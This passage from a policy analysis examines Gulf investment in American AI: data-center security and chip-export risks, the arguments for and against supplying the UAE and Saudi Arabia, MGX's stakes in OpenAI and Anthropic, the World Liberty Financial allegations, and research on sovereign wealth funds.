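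Model weights are also a target, because a thief who copies them gets a finished model without paying to train it. Even a data center that only answers users' questions needs a copy of the weights. In late 2024, researchers from CSIS and elsewhere toured a data center that G42 runs with Microsoft. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that they were told its security matched normal American commercial standards, and that they found no evidence against this. They doubted that such standards, in Abu Dhabi or in the United States, would be enough against a foreign government's spies.

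The host government could also steal the models. CSIS notes that DarkMatter, an Emirati firm tied to years of covert hacking and surveillance, dissolved after a scandal in 2019 and that G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. OpenAI and Oracle operate Stargate UAE, which keeps G42 away from the software, but G42 still builds the site. The surest protection is for American companies to keep their most valuable models in the United States, but the published terms do not require that.

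American companies could also come to depend on the Gulf. If OpenAI ran much of its service from Abu Dhabi, the UAE could threaten to cut the power or raise the price during a dispute. The Diffusion Rule limited this risk with its 7% cap, and no published cap has replaced it. The UAE has promised to fund equal capacity in the United States, and American companies could move their work there, though probably not at short notice if those data centers were already full. For now the risk is small because so little capacity is running in the Gulf. The UAE would also depend on the United States, because its data centers would need new American chips every few years to stay competitive.

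The fifth risk, military attack, became real in March 2026, when Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Customers still had disrupted service six months later, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video in which they named Stargate as a target and showed it on a map next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed.

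Six unnamed people told Reuters that the UAE's response is to replace the single campus with smaller sites around the country. Some could go underground, and air defenses would surround them. Reuters couldn't establish whether the UAE had approved the plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule. Smaller sites would limit the damage from any one missile, but each would need its own guards and inspectors, and training one large model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place. Concrete would also do little to protect the power lines and cables outside. Export licenses can't reduce this risk, which is the only one of the five that has already done visible damage to data centers in the Gulf.

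### The case for supplying the Gulf

Supporters of the exports think countries like the UAE could align with either the United States or China. They expect a country that builds its data centers with American chips to also use American software and cloud services, and to have a lot to lose by angering Washington. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as part of "Compute Diplomacy".

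G42 is the best evidence for this view. To get American chips, it removed Chinese hardware that its representative said had cost between $1.7 billion and $2 billion. One representative admitted to the CSIS group that much of the equipment had already lost much of its value. Still, Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei machines, so G42 did more than make a promise. Humain has publicly vowed not to buy any Huawei equipment.

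Supporters also worry about who would sell chips to the Gulf if the United States refused. Huawei has tried to sell its AI chips to the UAE. A Chinese-built cluster in Abu Dhabi could serve customers across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia, and Washington would have no say over who used it. OpenAI estimates that Stargate UAE could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half of the world's population. The United States may also not be able to build power plants and data centers fast enough at home, in which case it would be better to have the extra capacity in a friendly country than to go without it.

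### The case against

Critics worry first about who would control the computing power. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are authoritarian monarchies, and large clusters of chips could help their security services watch dissidents. The clusters could also become a strategic asset if AI grows as important as the companies building it expect. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called the November 2025 export approvals an "extraordinary national security mistake" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Trump Administration's Decision to Authorize AI-Chip Exports to Saudi Arabia and UAE*, 2025).

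They also doubt that the UAE has chosen a side. China is its largest trading partner, with $82 billion in non-oil trade in 2023. Emirati officials told the CSIS group that they were decoupling from China in AI but wanted to keep broader economic ties. The state telecoms company e& works with Microsoft, but in February 2024 it also signed a new agreement with Huawei that covers its data centers. The CSIS group found it odd that China had not complained when G42 removed Chinese hardware, and thought the two governments might have a quiet understanding, though China could have had other reasons to stay silent.

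The critics' best argument is that exporting the chips weakens American leverage. G42 gave up its Chinese equipment while the United States was still withholding most of the chips G42 wanted. A threat to cut off supply is less believable once the buyer has the chips and American companies have customers and expensive buildings in Abu Dhabi. CSIS advised Washington in early 2025 to support projects led by Microsoft and to be cautious about the UAE's wider ambitions, but the July 2026 rule went well beyond that advice.

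The two sides differ most over what would happen if the United States sold fewer chips to the Gulf. Supporters' arguments conflict on this point. If China can't match American chips at scale, as CSIS judged in early 2025, the United States can ask for a lot in return and has little reason to fear that a delay will send the Gulf to Huawei. If Huawei is a serious alternative, there is more reason to sell quickly, but American chips do less to secure the Gulf's loyalty. Critics have a similar problem when they warn that chips sold to the Gulf could be diverted to China. Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the United States has been willing to consider selling China itself some chips of the H200 class, a generation behind the GB300. That makes diversion a weaker reason to refuse Abu Dhabi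 those older chips, though the argument still holds for newer ones.

### Bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress would tighten chip controls, but only the Chip Security Act would make much direct difference to the Gulf. As introduced, it would require exported chips to have some means of verifying their location, which would make diversion from a Gulf data center easier to detect. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China and other adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales. The MATCH Act is mainly about getting allies to restrict chipmaking equipment.

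In November 2026 the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass the bills, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the annual defense bill. Hancock reports that turmoil at Nvidia that month, when its chief executive resigned, had given lawmakers new arguments. The chief executive has since returned. Even if the bills pass, the executive branch will issue the licenses, and the Commerce Department has until April 2027 to decide what G42 must do to keep buying chips without a license.

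## Whether the money buys influence over AI companies and AI policy

An investor can influence an AI company through the rights attached to its shares or through the company's need for its money in later rounds. It can also seek favors from the government that regulates the company. Each route would leave different evidence. Voting rights and board seats appear in charters and contracts. Evidence of dependence would be a decision that the company made or dropped because the investor might otherwise withhold money. Influence over a government is the hardest to prove, because an official who does an investor a favor can nearly always give another reason for it.

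### Votes and board seats

Investors had transferred the first $11 billion of OpenAI's autumn round by 6 November 2026, and the round might eventually reach $20 billion, according to الاقتصادية's *"أوبن إيه آي" تجمع 11 مليار دولار بتقييم 1.25 تريليون دولار*. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $11 billion buys about 0.9% of the company, and $20 billion would buy about 1.6%. Emirati funds supplied only part of the $11 billion, so their new stake is below 0.9%. MGX also owns OpenAI shares from earlier rounds, but the size of that holding isn't public.

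A stake of this size would carry little weight in any large company, and at OpenAI the shareholders don't choose the board. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the for-profit company's directors. The foundation owned about 26% of the company at the time, slightly less than Microsoft, but its power over the board doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Its safety committee can also halt the release of a model. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, however, so the foundation is less independent of the company than it sounds.

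Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined OpenAI's board in January 2025, has a business tie to MGX. He runs BlackRock's infrastructure arm, which invests in data centers alongside MGX. He doesn't represent MGX, but he has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Anthropic's founders and a trust together control the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, sets out several classes of stock. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. Ordinary investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each. Class N shares have the same economic value but no vote, and belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google.

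Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. The existing trustees appoint new ones, so no investor can buy a seat on the trust. But the founders and employees together can overrule it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

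MGX is among Anthropic's largest institutional investors, leaving aside founders and strategic shareholders, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). Its $20 billion paper gain allows a rough estimate of its voting power. The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), which implies about $1.76 trillion at the closing price MGX used to calculate its gain. The gain alone equals 1.1% of that, and the stake must be worth more because the gain excludes what MGX paid. If MGX had paid $10 billion, it would own about 1.7% of Anthropic and, assuming it holds Class A shares, have a little over 1% of the general vote. The founders could outvote MGX and all other investors combined.

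Other state investors have had a bigger role than MGX in some rounds. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, was one of six co-leads in Anthropic's $65 billion round, according to the list of backers it published (GIC, 2026). MGX was one of 18 other "significant investors" on that list.

Neither company's voting structure rules out a board observer seat, and it is unclear whether any Gulf investor has one. Information may matter more to MGX than votes, because it owns shares in three competing AI developers. Varghese reports that MGX's directors discussed revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, at a meeting chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon. Revenue figures are ordinary information for an investor, but training methods or release plans would be far more sensitive.

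### The next funding round

In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes much of his reasoning. Amodei estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and thought it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without it. He accepted that taking the money would enrich dictators. He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

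A year earlier Anthropic had been stricter, at least towards Saudi Arabia. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. It did not rule out Abu Dhabi, and a Mubadala company became the largest buyer, paying about $500 million for non-voting shares.

In his 2025 message, Amodei limited Gulf investors to "purely financial" stakes. He was more worried about data centers in the Gulf, which would put chips and models within reach of those governments. But he also saw that a financial stake could bring leverage, because an investor that might join the next round gains some soft power, and the largest sums might be hard to get without concessions. He wanted Anthropic to raise what it could without making concessions, and to refuse if an investor asked for any.

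Limiting investors to financial stakes doesn't solve this problem, because the pressure Amodei described doesn't depend on the terms of a contract. A company that expects to ask Abu Dhabi for $5 billion next year may decide not to criticize Abu Dhabi this year, even if nobody at MGX raises the subject. Amodei's argument that Anthropic may take Emirati money because its rivals do could also justify taking Saudi money or building in the Gulf. His defense was that a company can favor a rule against something and still do it while its competitors are free to. That position is consistent, but it makes the company's standards depend partly on what its competitors do.

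Gulf investors' leverage over an AI company depends on how badly it needs their money, and Anthropic needs it much less than it did in 2025. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, and Zinner estimates that the share sale and an accompanying private sale raised about $117 billion net. About $71 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the year from October 2026. None of the seven buyers in the private sale was a Gulf fund, and Bloomberg reported that orders for the public shares were almost seven times the number on offer. Anthropic could probably have done without MGX. It may need outside capital again, since its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, but a listed company can raise money from thousands of investors.

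Anthropic's suppliers have firmer leverage than its Gulf shareholders do. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic put AMD's chips to use. These terms show that an investor with no vote can still have strong leverage if it also provides something the company can't easily replace, though they don't show that either supplier has pressed Anthropic to change anything.

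OpenAI is more exposed. It has not gone public, and in October it was reportedly seeking both money and computing capacity from the UAE.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi on 2 November for the signing of four agreements, four days before OpenAI was reported to have the first $11 billion. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the agreements. In one, OpenAI's models help officials check permit applications against government rules, starting with food imports. The officials make the final decisions, and the models run in data centers inside the UAE. In another, Mubadala will use AI to find investments and assess their risks, working with OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42. Inception42 also signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. The fourth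 agreement concerns energy.

Abu Dhabi is an investor in OpenAI, a customer, a builder of its data centers and perhaps soon a larger supplier of computing power. The agreements could be ordinary sales, since a government that wants to use AI widely has good reason to buy from a leading developer. They could also have helped to close the funding round. The dates fit both explanations. A clause making the investment conditional on the agreements would show that the two were linked, and an unusually low price would suggest it. It would be more worrying if OpenAI's models began to handle political subjects differently when run inside the UAE.

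### When investors have changed an AI company

OpenAI's history shows that investors can get the outcome they want without controlling the board. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no board seat, offered to hire him and any employees who followed him. Nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, most of the directors who had removed him left, and Microsoft held an observer seat for a time. The employees' threat probably mattered most, but it was believable because Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them.

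Funding terms have also put pressure on OpenAI to restructure. In the October 2024 round, MGX's first, the new money would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured within two years, according to The New York Times. SoftBank's March 2025 agreement let it cut its investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, however, it had dropped a plan to end the nonprofit's control, so the investors didn't get everything they might have wanted.

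MGX accepted the 2024 terms along with the other investors, so the episode reveals little about what Abu Dhabi in particular wanted. The terms also concerned OpenAI's legal form. Pressure over safety tests, model releases or lobbying on chip exports would be harder for outsiders to see, because funding contracts rarely cover such decisions. A Gulf investor would have more reason to care about chip exports than about most safety questions. But OpenAI's interests on exports already match Abu Dhabi's because it will operate a data center there, so its support for them would be weak evidence that an investor had influenced it.

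### The Trump family's crypto company

The most serious allegations of Emirati influence over American AI policy concern a cryptocurrency business, World Liberty Financial, rather than shares in an AI company. Donald Trump and his sons launched the business in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. The fullest list of allegations is in a staff report from the Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee, and it relies heavily on press investigations.

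A company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The parties kept the deal secret. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board.

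The other deal involved MGX directly. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's new stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in Binance, a crypto exchange. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar for each token, usually invests it in something safe like Treasury bills, and keeps the interest. World Liberty could therefore earn interest on the $2 billion for as long as Binance held the tokens. At a 4% yield that is $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Senate Democrats cite. The purchase also raised the amount of USD1 in circulation from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion.

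The White House has said that the president's assets are in a trust that his children manage, and that he has no conflict of interest. World Liberty has said that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the sale of the 49% stake. The trust is a weak answer because Trump knows what his family owns and his children profit from it. World Liberty's reply is more relevant, but even if it is correct, both men could have learned who the buyer was before they made decisions about the UAE.

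The Senate Democrats list ten American decisions that helped the UAE or companies linked to it. They say these raise "the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, which is a more cautious claim than their report's title, *American National Security for Sale*. Most of the decisions have at least one other plausible explanation.

| Date | Decision | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | CFIUS cleared G42's stake in Cerebras | CFIUS clears most deals, and this review began under Biden |
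| May 2025 | Treasury announced a fast track for known investors | Trump had called for one in February, for investors from all allied countries |
| May 2025 | Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule | The rule also capped chip sales to many other countries, and Nvidia opposed it |
| May 2025 | The State Department approved a $1.4 billion arms sale | The United States has long sold arms to the UAE |
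| May 2025 | The two governments reached a preliminary deal on 500,000 chips a year | The UAE promised to invest in American data centers |
| May 2025 | The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against Binance | It had already dropped cases against other crypto companies |
| October 2025 | Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | Trump had pardoned other crypto founders, and Binance had its own dealings with World Liberty |
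| November 2025 | Commerce let G42 buy 35,000 chips | Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same permission |
| January 2026 | MGX acquired 15% of TikTok's American business | ByteDance had to sell, and Oracle and Silver Lake bought equal stakes |
| February 2026 | G42 announced a role in a State Department program on AI supply chains | The program includes several allied countries |

Timing alone is weak evidence that the payments bought influence. The Senate Democrats chose decisions that helped the UAE, so their list would look one-sided even if the payments had no effect. A fair test would also include decisions that went against Abu Dhabi or gave it less than it wanted, such as G42's November 2025 chip license, which fell well short of the preliminary deal.

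Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same chip allowance as G42 on the same day, although no Saudi investor is known to have bought a comparable stake in World Liberty. That suggests Abu Dhabi didn't need the crypto deal to get its 35,000 chips. But the comparison is only partial, because Saudi Arabia has ties to the Trump family too. PIF put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, after Trump's first term. One would also expect equal treatment if both countries had bought goodwill.

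In July 2026, the Commerce Department gave the UAE its license exemption but gave Saudi Arabia nothing similar. This difference fits the Senate Democrats' theory better than most of the decisions on their list do. But it also fits the department's own explanation, that the UAE had helped in the war with Iran, and one comparison isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

The Democrats' case is strongest as a complaint about conflicts of interest. A foreign official who wanted American chips put a large sum into the incoming president's family business, and two of the official's executives joined its board. That would be a serious problem even if every later decision had been correct, because the public can't tell which interest the president was serving. To show that the money changed policy, investigators would need messages or testimony from officials who took the stake into account.

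Some of the exchange between Emirati money and American policy was public. The May 2025 agreement paired chips for Abu Dhabi with Emirati funding for American data centers, and Abu Dhabi's ability to invest clearly helped it in that deal. Governments routinely bargain this way, and Congress and the press can judge published terms but not a secret share purchase.

### Research on sovereign wealth funds

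Economists have studied whether sovereign wealth funds behave like other investors, mostly with data from before the AI boom. In *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar examined about 2,700 deals by 29 funds between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians involved in their management were much more likely to invest at home. They also tended to invest in industries whose valuations were high and later fell. This looks more like political pressure to support local business, or poor judgment, than a plan to gain influence abroad.

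*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, a 2015 paper by Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, bears more directly on corporate influence. They compared about a thousand sovereign fund purchases of shares in listed companies between 1980 and 2012 with similar purchases by private investors. Share prices rose after both, but less when the buyer was a sovereign fund. The gap was larger when the fund took a board seat, or when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Sales growth and return on assets at the companies the sovereign funds invested in also declined over the next three years. The researchers concluded that political influence reduced the companies' value.

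For their 2010 paper *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments*, Kathryn Dewenter, Xi Han and Paul Malatesta followed companies for three years after a sovereign fund invested in them. In slightly over half, at least one event suggested that the fund was monitoring or influencing the company. Some of those events might have happened anyway, so the test is loose, but the result is evidence against the idea that state funds are always passive.

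These results apply only partly to MGX. If board seats and large stakes make political influence more likely, a holding of 1% or 2% in a company whose founders or foundation control the board should worry people less than the amount invested suggests. But the two studies of listed companies mostly measured share prices and business performance. A fund could affect neither and still learn a company's plans or gain a powerful ally in Washington on chip exports. There are also too few frontier AI companies for a statistical study to separate the effect of Gulf money from everything else that has happened to them since 2024.
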